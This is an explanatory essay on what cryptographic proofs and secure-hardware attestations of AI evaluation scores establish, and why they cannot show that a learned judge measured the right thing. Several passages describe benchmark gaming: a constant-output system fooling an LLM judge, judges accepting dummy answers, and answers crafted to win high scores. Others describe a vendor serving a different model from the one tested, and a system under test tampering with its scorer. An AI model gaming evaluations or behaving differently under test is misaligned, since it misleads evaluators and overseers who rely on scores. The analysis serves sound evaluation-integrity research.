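# Intact scores and valid scores: what cryptographic proof of an AI evaluation result does and does not establish when the metric is learned

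## Two questions about a score: was it computed as claimed, and does it measure what it should?

In an AI evaluation, an evaluator gives an AI model a set of questions or tasks, scores the answers and reports the result, often as a single number. Developers quote these numbers when they release a model, and legislators have begun to rely on them too. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) notes that Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act names benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) among the indicators for classifying models by systemic risk. In a growing share of evaluations, another AI model does the scoring. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government AI institutes, describes automated grading, often by a large language model, as increasingly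 central to how organisations compare AI capabilities. Automated grading can handle large numbers of answers and applies the same procedure to every model.

An AI evaluation score can mislead in two largely unrelated ways. Somebody may have altered it, or computed it with a different model or different questions from those stated. The scoring program may also have measured the wrong thing, even if the score is exactly what it produced. Cryptography protects strongly against tampering and substitution, which makes it easy to assume that it also shows the program measured the right thing.

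Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, built a system that returns the same text whatever the question. It scored 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversational questions graded by a language model, when the best verified score of a real model was 8.96. If the evaluator signed the 9.55 with a cryptographic key and published it with fingerprints of the questions, the answers and the grading code, anyone could check that the signature was valid, the files matched and the arithmetic was correct. The score would still be worthless as a measure of how well the system answers questions, because its output does not depend on the question.

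### From a question to a claim

The evaluator gives a question x to the model under test, which produces an answer a. A judge J takes the pair and returns a score, s = J(x, a). The score should measure a target quality Q, such as correctness or harmlessness, and Q(x, a) is the true value of that quality for this answer. Nobody observes Q directly in an automated evaluation, and J would be unnecessary if doing so were easy. For the fixed text, J(x, a) is near the top of the scale although Q(x, a) is at the bottom.

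Q must be defined before anyone can ask whether J tracks it, and evaluators often skip this step. In *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024) separate four levels: a broad background concept such as "harmful", an explicit definition of it, the instrument that measures it, and the individual measurements. They observe that machine-learning practice appears to jump from the background concept straight to the instrument. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that some 78 percent of the articles defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested.

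After scoring n answers, the evaluator computes the average score, (1/n) Σ J(xᵢ, aᵢ). This average describes the model's performance on those n questions, but a reader usually wants to know how it would do on questions of that kind in general. Researchers at the US standards agency NIST call this generalized accuracy, and they used statistical models to estimate it for 22 language models on three benchmarks. The judge's random errors tend to cancel out over many questions, but averaging does not reduce an error that is always in the same direction, however large n is.

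The next step is the record, which holds the average and as much of the set-up as the evaluator chooses to write down. Evaluation Cards' *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure*, a public collection of model results, reports that 78 percent of results leave out at least one item of the set-up, most often the output length or the decoding settings, which control how a model picks each next word. Outsiders cannot independently re-run an evaluation with such details missing.

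The last step in the chain is a reader's claim about the model, which can go well beyond what was measured. Salaudeen and colleagues illustrate this with olympiad mathematics, where the same record can be used to support three different statements. That a system solved 15 of 20 problems is a measurement. Saying that it is proficient in competition algebra is an interpretation of that measurement, and saying that it has human-level mathematical reasoning is a broader claim that 20 problems only weakly support.

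### Learned metrics and written rules

Some scorers follow a rule that a person wrote. A string match compares the answer with a stored one, a unit test runs submitted code and checks its output, and a proof checker accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the permitted rules. These scorers can also measure Q incorrectly. A string match rejects a correct answer that is worded unexpectedly, and a unit test passes a program that works only on the tested cases. But a reader can inspect the rule and work out beforehand which answers it will accept.

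A learned metric is a scoring function produced by training. For example, developers train a toxicity classifier on comments that people have labelled as toxic or harmless, and it then scores unlabelled comments. A learned metric's criterion is encoded in numerical weights, billions of them if the metric is a language model. Even if the developer publishes every weight, nobody can list the answers that would earn a high score.

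The judge in an evaluation is usually a general-purpose language model. Its developers trained it to predict text and then to follow instructions, and the evaluator turns it into a grader by adding only a prompt. The prompt in *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) is typical. It tells the model that it is an impartial evaluator and instructs it to assess correctness, completeness and quality, then give one number between a stated minimum and maximum, without explanation. The question, a reference answer where one exists, and the candidate answer follow. The model weighs the three qualities against one another internally, and the single number doesn't show how. The evaluator also chooses the scale. *UQLM* (2025), a software package for estimating how uncertain a model's answers are, offers scoring templates with two, three or five grades as well as a continuous one.

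A reward model is a learned metric whose scores are used to train another model or select among its outputs. Usually, people compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. If r(x, a) and r(x, b) are the scores of answers a and b to question x, training treats 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, a) − r(x, b))) as the probability that a person prefers a, and adjusts the reward model's weights to make people's actual choices more probable. The model therefore learns from preferences, which are only an indirect measure of correctness. If raters tend to favour confident prose, the reward model will tend to favour it too.

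Language-model judges can do the same work without that training. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) describes best-of-N, the simplest form of selection, in which a model writes N answers to a question, the judge gives each an integer score from 0 to 100, and the procedure keeps the highest-scoring answer, or the earliest in a tie. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), a judge scores outputs from 0 to 9 to train another model on tasks where no written rule can check the answer. Its prompt includes an instruction to look for answers crafted to obtain a high score and to rate them as very poor. The prompt includes this because the candidate answer is part of the judge's input, so its author can try to influence the grade in a way that isn't possible with a string match.

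Most of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, which appeared at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, still used written scoring rules. Of these benchmarks, 81.3 percent used exact matching at least in part, 17.1 percent used a language-model judge at least in part, and only 3.1 percent relied on a judge alone. Later guidance from the government institutes suggests that judges are now more common than these figures indicate.

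### What a checked record establishes

A score has integrity when the stated model, data and scoring code produced the recorded number and nobody has altered it since. Several tools help to establish this. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. Finding a second file with the same fingerprint is infeasible, so anyone who recomputes the hash will notice a swapped test set. A digital signature ties a statement's contents to its author's identity, which is why the Coalition for Secure AI (2026), an industry group, recommends that producers of machine-learning files make signed claims about them. A commitment is a published value that fixes a hidden file, such as model weights, so that the owner cannot later change the file unnoticed. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026) extends this principle to the whole procedure with a registration that fixes the task, the model, the budgets, the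 validity rules and the statistical analysis before an AI research agent starts its run.

An attestation is a signed statement, usually from secure hardware, that specific code ran on specific inputs and produced a specific output. In *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025), the statement binds hashes of the model, the audit code and the audit data to one aggregate result. A zero-knowledge proof serves a similar purpose but relies on mathematics. It shows that a computation was correct while revealing nothing else about its private inputs.

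All these tools work the same way whatever the scorer is. Schnabl and colleagues list candidate benchmarks for their protocol that range from multiple-choice questions with fixed labels to toxicity classifiers and language-model judges, and the hardware treats each one as audit code with a hash. The system Bicakci (2026) describes in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* would let an applicant or appeal board confirm that the approved model and rubric processed the unmodified proposal and that nobody changed the output. He writes that this does not establish whether the judgment was good, since a poorly trained model that an agency applies consistently will yield poor evaluations with flawless attestations.

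### What validity adds

Salaudeen and colleagues take their definition of validity from the professional standards for educational and psychological testing, which define it as the degree to which evidence and theory support the interpretation of test scores for a proposed use. Validity therefore comes in degrees and belongs to a particular interpretation of a score. The olympiad score may well support the claim that a system can solve textbook problems in linear algebra but not the claim that it reasons at an expert level. Asking whether a benchmark is valid is incomplete without naming the claim it is meant to support. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a policy brief from some of the same researchers, advises policymakers to ask what someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the two match.

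Salaudeen and colleagues acknowledge that not everyone defines validity this way. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) defines it more briefly as the extent to which a procedure measures what it purports to measure. For a single judge and a single target quality, the two definitions rarely lead to different conclusions. They do when a reader puts the score to a new use, and the longer definition is then safer because it requires new evidence for that use.

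Validity is also distinct from reliability, the tendency of an instrument to give the same reading under the same conditions. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, give the example of a thermometer stuck at one reading, which is perfectly stable but does not track temperature. They tested seven language-model judges on whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. They made some edits that should not have affected the verdict, such as a change of style, and others that should have reversed it, such as widening a finding about one river basin to all basins. With the judges set to comparable stability, they kept their verdict after 94.5 percent of the harmless edits but changed it after only 31.9 percent of the edits that should have reversed it. Rerunning those judges on secure hardware would reproduce the same errors.

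The relation between integrity and validity fits in one line. Write r for the recorded score, and suppose that r, J and Q use the same scale. Then

r − Q(x, a) = [r − J(x, a)] + [J(x, a) − Q(x, a)].

The left side is the reader's total error about this answer. Integrity makes the first bracket zero. The second bracket is the judge's own error, and verifying the computation does not change it, because Q is not among the hashed files or the proven steps. Evidence about the second bracket has to come from outside the computation, for instance from people who grade a sample of the same answers. Such evidence is often missing. Only 53.4 percent of the articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed offered any evidence that their benchmark measured its target. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments that ran until March 2026, describes consistent practices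 for supporting validity as only beginning to emerge.

### Four combinations

A record can be intact or altered, and the measurement behind it can be valid or invalid for the claim being made. All four combinations occur or easily could.

*Intact and valid.* *Reasoning Under Uncertainty* (2025) used written rules to extract answers wherever they worked, and a judge for one task in which models often implied an answer without stating it. The judge was given the expected answer and matched human decisions on 99 of 100 randomly chosen responses. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) reports agreement of 98 to 100 percent with a human annotator across three types of factual question. If an evaluator signs scores from judges like these, a reader has good reason to treat them as measures of correctness for the kinds of answers sampled. That limit matters because *Judging the Judges* (2024) found that Llama-2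 70B, whose verdicts agreed fairly well with people's on ordinary answers, misjudged a significant number of dummy answers. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) later found similar false acceptances in reward models.

*Intact and invalid.* The fixed text with its signed 9.55 is one example, but a score can be intact and invalid without any cheating. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) examines a study of language models working as a team, which was meant to count falsehoods that the models asserted. Its judge flagged any incompatible statement, so a model that reported a teammate's mistake could be marked as hallucinating. Such reports were more common under some of the conditions compared, so the error biased the comparison instead of adding noise to it. Labels from three capable judges reproduced the failure under the original scoring method,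 so a better judge would not have helped. The evaluator could have truthfully signed every one of those labels, and the score would still not have measured what it should.

*The measurement was valid, but the score was altered.* Bicakci lists, among other threats, an insider who changes a score after the model generates it and before it is recorded. Suppose a grant proposal deserves an 8, the judge returns 8, and the operator enters 5. The reader sees only the 5, which supports no conclusion about the proposal. Signing the output inside the secure hardware exposes this change at once, whereas validating the judge, however carefully, would not.

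*Altered and invalid.* In the last case, someone raises the fixed text's score from 9.55 to 9.8 before publication. An auditor compares the record with the signed output, finds the discrepancy and restores the 9.55. The record is now correct, but a reader who takes it as a measure of the system's ability to answer questions is still about as wrong as before.

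## How a score is tied to the computation that produced it

An auditor who restores a tampered 9.8 to 9.55 needs a trustworthy copy of the original output. If the model's developer also runs the evaluation, the developer's signature is not enough, because a developer can sign an invented number. Outsiders could repeat the evaluation only if they had the model's weights, which commercial developers usually keep secret. The developer therefore has to provide evidence that the computation took place as stated. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) calls this "verifiable testing", which means certifying that a reported metric comes from the declared test data and the committed model under a specified evaluation protocol.

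The evidence can come from mathematics or from hardware. The two approaches differ in how much computation they require and in whom the reader still has to trust.

### Proving the answers in zero knowledge

In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024), South, Camuto and colleagues demonstrated the mathematical approach end-to-end for arbitrary machine-learning models, which they describe as the first such demonstration. A zkSNARK is a short zero-knowledge proof that the verifier can check quickly without exchanging messages with the prover.

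The provider first exports the trained model to ONNX, a standard file format for neural networks. The program ezkl turns the file into a circuit, a list of equations that all hold only if every step of the model's calculation is correct. Most of a neural network consists of weighted sums. To check a sum of N inputs z₁, …, z_N with weights w₁, …, w_N, the circuit contains the running totals m₀ = 0 and mᵢ = mᵢ₋₁ + wᵢzᵢ, and the last total is the result. If the provider claims any other result, at least one of these equations fails. Look-up tables handle functions that addition and multiplication cannot express, and fixed-point numbers replace the model's decimals. Extra equations compute H(W), a hash of the model's weights W. A setup procedure then derives two keys from the circuit, a large one for making proofs and a small one for checking them.

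Next, the provider runs the model on the test questions in the ordinary way and saves each question x with its answer a. It then generates a proof for each pair, using the weights as a secret input and the question as a public one. The proof reveals a and H(W) but not W. For a language model, the provider must generate a separate proof for each token (a word or part of a word) in the answer. It can compute these proofs in parallel because it already has the whole answer.

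Finally, the provider combines the proofs. The simplest method is to publish them in a bundle, so that anyone can verify each proof and calculate the score. For a small classifier of handwritten digits, the bundle for the whole test set is less than 100 MB. But a bundle exposes every answer, which a competitor could use to train a copy of the model. To prevent this, the provider can build another circuit that checks all the proofs and outputs only the score, although this also hides individual mistakes from outside examiners.

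Suppose a verifier has checked a bundle of n proofs and they all carry the same hash h. The verifier may then believe this statement:

The provider knew weights W such that H(W) = h and f(xᵢ; W) = aᵢ for i = 1, …, n.

Here f is the function that the circuit encodes, a slightly rounded version of the original model. If the provider publishes only the score m, the verifier is instead justified in believing that some hidden answers satisfy these equations and that the stated scoring formula, applied to them, gives m. In either case, a false statement has a tiny probability of passing verification. Wang (2026) bounds this probability at about 3 × 10⁻³⁷ for a 32-layer model in NanoZK, a later system that proves a language model's computation layer by layer.

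The verifier does not need to trust the provider or a hardware manufacturer, but some trust is still required. South and colleagues use a setup that depends on secret random numbers, and anyone who kept those numbers could undermine the security of the proofs. Their setup parameters come from a public ceremony with many contributors, which is safe as long as at least one of them destroyed their secret. NanoZK uses a different kind of commitment and needs no such ceremony. The circuit must also represent the intended calculation. Chen, Tang and Kang (2025) write in *ZKTorch* that such proofs depend on this and on the security of the cryptography. If a programming error makes the circuit compute the wrong average, the provider will still obtain a valid proof of that result.

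A proof about the test questions does not show which model the public later uses. South and colleagues imagine a vendor that tunes a model for safety, reports its good safety results and then serves the untuned version because that version performs better. They call this a Volkswagen scenario, after the carmaker whose diesel engines ran cleanly only under test conditions.

Their remedy is to let users challenge the provider. A user who received the answer a* to a question x* can demand a new proof, which must carry the same hash h as the benchmark proofs. The provider can answer immediately and prove later, because saving the inputs and outputs adds almost no overhead. This delay weakens the guarantee slightly, because the new proof shows only that the committed model can produce a* from x*. A cheaper model that happened to give the same answer would escape detection. Random challenges still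 make substitution risky. If a provider uses another model for 5 percent of its answers, and each of those answers would fail a challenge, the probability that 60 random challenges miss them all is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6 percent.

### Running the audit inside secure hardware

Schnabl and colleagues' system, Attestable Audits, uses a trusted execution environment, or enclave, instead of the mathematical proof. An enclave is an isolated part of a computer with encrypted memory, designed so that the machine's operator cannot read or interfere with what runs inside it.

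Outsiders learn what software an enclave is running through remote attestation, which *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains in detail. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip derives a signing key from them, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key. When the enclave starts, each layer of software hashes the next before handing over control, and the chip signs a report of these hashes. An outsider checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of the software that should be running. This comparison is useful only if someone can rebuild that software from public source code and get an identical file, since a hash alone does not reveal what a program does. The outsider also supplies a fresh random number to include in the signed report, so that nobody can pass off an old report as new.

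The software must also be locked down. Trask and colleagues give the example of an enclave that still accepts remote logins. After the chip had signed the hashes, an administrator could log in and change the code, and the signed report would still look correct.

In an attestable audit, the enclave starts from a published software image and creates a pair of encryption keys. It attests to the image and the public key together, so anyone who encrypts a file with that key knows which software will decrypt it. The model provider sends the encrypted model, and the auditor sends encrypted audit code and test data that it agreed on with a regulator beforehand. Neither side sees the other's files. The enclave decrypts the files and runs the audit code against the model in a sandbox, which adds protection against malicious code in either party's files interfering with the measurements. The audit code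 outputs a single aggregate result R.

The enclave then hashes the model and the audit files, signs an attestation, publishes it together with R in a transparency log and shuts down. A transparency log is a public register of signed statements, designed so that nobody can remove or change an entry unnoticed. A reader who finds a valid entry may believe this statement:

A genuine enclave, started from the published image, loaded a model with hash h_M and audit files with hash h_A, ran the audit code on the test data and obtained R.

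This holds only if the signature covers R. Schnabl and colleagues write that the attestation binds the hashes to the result, but in their pseudocode the enclave signs only the two hashes and publishes R separately. If a developer implemented the pseudocode literally, someone could replace R before it reached the log without invalidating the signature.

Another enclave later serves the model to the public. It downloads the log entries, loads the provider's model and stops if the model's hash differs from the expected one. It then signs each reply together with the prompt, the model's hash and R. The signature gives users stronger evidence than a later zero-knowledge challenge, because it shows that the model produced the reply, not just that it could have.

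If a model is too large for the auditing enclave, an enclave can first compress it by storing its weights with fewer bits, then sign a statement linking the compressed version's hash to the original's. The provider can have the compressed version audited and deploy the original. The signed statement shows that the compressed model came from the original, but not that the two would earn the same score. In the prototype, the 4-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B answered 51.4 percent of the multiple-choice questions correctly and the 16-bit version answered 58.9 percent correctly, although the two also ran with different context sizes.

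Readers of the log have to trust the hardware vendor. Trask and colleagues argue that a false attestation would require the cloud provider and the hardware vendor to collude, which is reassuring if they are separate companies. Schnabl and colleagues used Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, so Amazon was both. They suggest repeating an audit on several vendors' hardware and letting each reader choose which attestation to believe. This strengthens integrity but weakens confidentiality, because a single broken enclave could leak the model or the test data.

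The public also depends on whoever has read the audit code. The log fixes the code's hash, but if the auditor shows the code only to a regulator, other readers cannot see how it turns answers into R. Details of the scoring can change the result. The prototype's figure of 51.4 percent counts replies the code could not parse as wrong answers, and excluding those replies raises it to 57.4 percent.

Secure hardware can also fail outright, and Schnabl and colleagues list several known kinds of weakness. In side-channel attacks, an attacker infers secrets from observable traces of a computation, such as patterns in encrypted memory. In active attacks, a malicious operator disturbs the enclave while it runs. In 2025, researchers reported a further weakness, memory aliasing, in which different addresses lead to the same physical memory and so defeat the isolation. Trask and colleagues warn in 2026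 that the whole scheme breaks down if a chip's secrets leak or the manufacturer mishandles its certification keys, and that a flaw in any layer of the trusted software can have a similar effect. These failures undermine the integrity of the score. Someone who obtained a signing key, for example, could attest to any score without running the evaluation. Attestations include the software and firmware versions, so a verifier can reject those with known flaws. But a signature made before a flaw was discovered remains formally valid, so readers of old log entries need to check whether the platform was sound.

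### Attesting a learned score

The 2025 prototype already used learned components to compute scores. Schnabl and colleagues ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. One was a multiple-choice test with a written scoring rule. In another, the model summarized news articles, and the audit code calculated a BERT score, which uses a language model's numerical representations of a summary and a reference text to measure how similar they are. The mean was about 0.47. In the third, a toxicity classifier flagged 2.4 percent of the model's replies. For a companion experiment outside the enclave, Schnabl and colleagues identify the classifier as a version of DistilBERT, a small language model.

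The classifier is part of the audit, so the hash of the audit files can fix its weights just as it fixes an answer key. The attested toxicity rate of 2.4 percent is only this classifier's count, and a second run might give a different one. The same 4-bit model had a rate of 2.0 percent on the same type of processor without an enclave. Schnabl and colleagues attribute the difference to random sampling of the model's answers.

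Zero-knowledge proofs take more work when the judge is a learned model. In South and colleagues' digit classifier, scoring means comparing each output with a stored label, which any reader can do. If the provider publishes all the answers and the judge's weights are public, readers can run the judge themselves. But if the provider wants to publish only the total, the aggregation circuit must contain the judge, and the provider has to prove that it ran a second neural network correctly on every answer. The statement being proved must then include hashes of the judge's weights and prompt, because otherwise the provider could choose a lenient judge after seeing the answers.

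Neither system fully covers a judge that the evaluator reaches over the internet, as with most commercial language models. An enclave could attest that it received a particular score from the judge's provider, but not which model produced it. To establish that, the provider would have to run the judge in an enclave too, or prove its output. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) found that none of four large providers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI) offered attested inference through its ordinary interface.

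Attested or proved judges may also differ from the judges that researchers have tested. Ordinary models use floating-point arithmetic, so their results can change slightly with the hardware and the order in which numbers are added. In *Sable* (2026), Solberg notes that a single changed token can alter all later ones. His proof system therefore replaces the model with a version that uses exact integer arithmetic. For Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight language model, the integer version's most likely next token matches the original's at 86.3 percent of positions in a standard text. For two newer Qwen models, accuracy on two common benchmarks stays within 1.7 percentage points of the original. The integer version may well be an equally good judge, but if researchers measured agreement with human graders using the original, they should repeat the measurement with the version that the proof covers.

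### Costs and readiness

Schnabl and colleagues' prototype was expensive to run. Producing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on an ordinary processor with the same number of cores in use, and $0.12 on a graphics processor (GPU). The paper's reported overhead of 21.7 times relative to GPUs compares the ordinary processor with the GPU and leaves out the enclave. The enclave adds another factor of about 2.2, so the attested audit cost about 48 times as much as the GPU run. Most of the enclave's own overhead came from having to rent a larger machine, since it ran only about 10 percent slower, at 1.84 tokens per second compared with 2.04.

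GPUs with built-in enclaves remove most of this overhead. Trask and colleagues put it at less than 5 percent on NVIDIA's H100, citing an article on NVIDIA's own website. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found a larger overhead, with latency rising by about 21 percent for Mistral-7B, a small language model, and by 27 to 30 percent for the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B.

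Newer hardware also extends the protection to models that need several GPUs, a case Schnabl and colleagues had listed as a limitation. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system that encrypts the links between GPUs and the link to the main processor. A remote verifier receives attestations from the GPUs and the main processor, and the GPU releases its session keys only after the chain of attestations is verified.

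In a 2026 pilot, Trask and colleagues used an H100 enclave to test Google DeepMind's proprietary Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on private prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Google did not see the prompts, and the evaluators did not see the weights. Both parties had to approve all code before it ran. If one wanted to hide part of its code, the system restricted that part to a list of permitted operations that could not send data out of the enclave. A 2024 trial with the UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic had involved only GPT-2, an old and openly available model, and five rows of test data.

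Zero-knowledge proofs initially required far more computing resources. South and colleagues needed 2,781 seconds to prove one inference of a nanoGPT model with only 250,000 parameters, and the proving key took up 219 GB. Checking the proof took under three seconds. In *ZKTorch*, Chen and colleagues estimated that general-purpose proof systems could need hundreds of hours to prove one inference of Llama2-7B, which has 7 billion parameters.

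Systems designed for language models are much faster. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) timed one of them, zkLLM, on the same 7-billion-parameter model. *zkComposer* (Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues, 2026) timed another, zkGPT, and cut its proving time by a factor of up to 6.84 by splitting each proof into parts that processor cores can compute at the same time. Solberg's paper includes the largest models and also reports figures for FlashProve, a system from Anthropic.

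| System | Model | Proving time | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ezkl (South and colleagues) | nanoGPT, 250,000 parameters | 2,781 s for one inference | Yes |
| zkGPT (Sanjaya and colleagues) | GPT-2 | 147.7 s for 64 tokens | Yes |
| zkLLM (*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*) | Llama-2-7B | 388.3 s for one inference | Yes |
| Sable (Solberg) | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | No |
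| FlashProve (Solberg) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion parameters | about 111 tokens per second | Yes |

The systems ran on different hardware and prove somewhat different statements, so the table supports only rough comparisons. Hardware makes a large difference. On an ordinary processor, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) measured only 57.1 tokens per minute for a model with 0.27 billion parameters. The ratio of proving time to ordinary running time is more informative. It was about 1,560 for zkGPT, since GPT-2 processed the same 64 tokens in 94.55 milliseconds, and is between 41 and 50 for Sable.

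Sable achieves this partly by giving up zero knowledge. Its proofs reveal some information about the calculation, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would leak a secret model's weights, so he recommends the system for models with public weights. Sable's proofs cover the whole reply, including the random choices and the point at which the model stopped. FlashProve hides the weights, but by default each proof covers only one new token, the model's most likely continuation of a 1,024-token text. It does not check random sampling, and if a provider cuts a reply short, the proof still verifies for the shorter reply. These limits matter less for a judge that reads a short answer and returns a single digit.

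Proving an evaluation is already practical in some cases. Solberg puts the price of proving a 4,096-token request at 6.4 cents. At that rate, proofs for 500 questions of this length would cost $32 and take about 13 hours on one GPU. Adding a judge of the same size that reads texts of similar length would roughly double both figures. The evaluator would also have to store the proofs, at 134.8 MiB per request of this length, and combine them into a score.

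*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes an alternative that requires less computation. The provider commits to all the intermediate values of the calculation, which takes 5.8 milliseconds, and then reveals only those along a path through the network. Verification takes about 12 milliseconds. Each check covers only a small part of the calculation, so the guarantee is weaker than a proof of every step.

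Assessments of readiness are more cautious than the latest measurements. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes proof systems for language models as "early-stage infrastructure". In September 2026, before Solberg published his results, Ansari rated zero-knowledge proofs of inference as requiring research and development, his category for technology roughly 5 to 10 years away. He considered their cost orders of magnitude too high for commercial use. He rated attested inference in secure hardware as near-term, about 2 to 3 years away, and attributed the delay to providers' product decisions because the technology already exists. The ratings are largely Ansari's own judgement, although a second rater checked seven of the twenty and agreed exactly on five.

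Ansari's assessment of proofs concerns commercial services that would attach a proof to every output. An evaluator can wait overnight for a result, so Solberg's figures suggest that proved evaluations of open-weight models could arrive before such services do. Evaluation products have not yet adopted either method. Ansari found that Amazon, Google and OpenAI all offered tools that report evaluation results, but none of the tools signed the results cryptographically. He also rated attestable evaluation results as requiring research and development.

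## Which kinds of corruption the checks catch and which they cannot

A valid proof or attestation leaves little doubt about how an evaluator obtained a score. It does not catch or correct the judge's own mistakes, and better cryptography would not change that, because the limit comes from the information available to the verifier.

### Why a verifier cannot detect a wrong judgment

Someone who checks a score has the hashes of the model, the judge and the test data (h_M, h_J and h_D), the score s, and a proof or attestation π. A fixed procedure V turns these into a decision:

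V(h_M, h_J, h_D, s, π) = accept or reject.

The verifier V does not take the target quality Q as an input. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model may give different answers to question x. Suppose answer a is correct, answer b is wrong, and the judge gives both the same high score, J(x, a) = J(x, b) = s. In both cases, this judge did give this model's answer the score s. A proof system has to accept honest proofs of true statements, so V accepts both. If the evaluator publishes only the score, nobody can tell the two zero-knowledge proofs apart, since a detectable difference would reveal something about the answer beyond its score.

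The argument also works with probabilities. If 90 percent of the answers a judge passes are correct, then 90 percent of the answers with a verified pass are correct too. Verification guards against an invented pass, but the other 10 percent are still wrong. The chance of a false proof is already so small that lowering it further would make no practical difference.

The designers of these systems don't claim that a proof shows the evaluation is valid. In South and colleagues' formal description, the proved quantity can be the average gap between the model's outputs and a set of stored labels, (1/N) Σ |yᵢ − f(xᵢ)|, where the label yᵢ is treated as the truth. If a person labelled a handwritten 7 as a 1, a model that reads it correctly is marked wrong, and the proof still verifies. South and colleagues write that an attestation is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". Schnabl and colleagues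 list six security goals for their audits, none of which requires the benchmark to measure what its name suggests. The goals cover the identity of the model and the audit, confidentiality, transparency, the deletion of user data between sessions, and the authenticity of replies.

South and colleagues point out that if the evaluator publishes the model's outputs along with the proofs, outsiders could look for problems the original test was not designed to find. For example, they might find that a face-recognition model with good overall accuracy works much better on white and male faces. The proofs guarantee that the outputs came from the model, but outsiders have to judge their quality themselves.

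### Putting the target quality into the proof

The evaluator can avoid the problem by proving Q itself if Q can be written as a rule. Suppose a model is asked for the prime factors of 8,051 and answers 83 and 97. A program can check that both numbers are prime and that their product is 8,051. An answer that passes these checks is correct by definition, so a proof that the program ran properly and accepted the answer also proves that the answer is correct. Formal mathematics comes close to this, although someone still has to check that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem.

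No such rule exists for harmlessness, helpfulness, or whether a change to a program properly fixes a bug. The evaluator can only write a substitute rule and hope that it agrees with Q. The rule's error then replaces the judge's error, J(x, a) − Q(x, a), and a proof can detect neither. Two audits of coding benchmarks show how large the rule's error can be, even when specialists write and review the rules.

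SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks from open-source Python projects. Each task gives the model a description of a real problem and the code from before the fix. The model passes if its change satisfies a set of hidden tests. "Verified" refers to human review, not cryptography. Three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks, and OpenAI selected the 500 from these.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review, of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers examined each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4 percent of them. In 35.5 percent of the 138 tasks, the tests accepted only one particular implementation. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never named, so correct solutions that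 used another name failed. In a further 18.8 percent, the tests checked for features that the description left out. One description covered a single problem, but the tests came from a code change that fixed three.

These percentages apply to tasks that OpenAI chose because o3 struggled with them, so the rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower. Even so, 59.4 percent of 138 is 82 tasks, or about 16 percent of the full set. A model that solved all the other tasks and none of these would score about 84 percent, and the best published score was already 80.9 percent.

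OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. Leading models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of them are broken. A review by AI agents and researchers found 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by engineers found 249. Both reviews covered only the 286 tasks that an automatic filter had flagged, so they would have missed any faults in the other 445.

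The errors in SWE-Bench Pro go in both directions. Overly strict tests fail good solutions, which lowers the score. Other tests check too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete solution can pass. The engineers considered this the most common problem in 9.4 percent of all tasks, while the agent-assisted review put the figure at 4.1 percent. A reader cannot assume that the errors cancel out. If 30 percent of the tasks are broken, only 70 percent are sound, so at least 10 points of the 80.3 percent score must come from passes on broken tasks.

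According to OpenAI, the tests were faulty because programmers had written them during ordinary collaboration to check one specific change, and the benchmark used them to judge any possible solution. This explanation involves no attacker. If an evaluator had run either benchmark in an enclave, the attestation would have been valid, and rerunning the same tests on the same solutions would normally have given the same score.

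### Five points of entry

A misjudged answer is one of several ways an evaluation can go wrong. The table lists five points where an error or attack can enter and shows whether the checks on the record catch it.

| Point of entry | Do checks on the record catch it? | What else is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Someone changes the number after scoring | Yes, if the signature or proof covers the number | A list of all runs, to expose selective reporting |
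| Someone swaps the scoring code or the judge | Yes, if the reader knows the correct hash | A review of the approved code |
| The system under test alters the scorer's environment | Only if the check covers the environment at the time of scoring | Isolation of the scorer |
| The answers leak beforehand | No | New or private questions, and a review of how the model solved them |
| An unaltered judge misreads an answer | No | Independent grading of a sample of answers |

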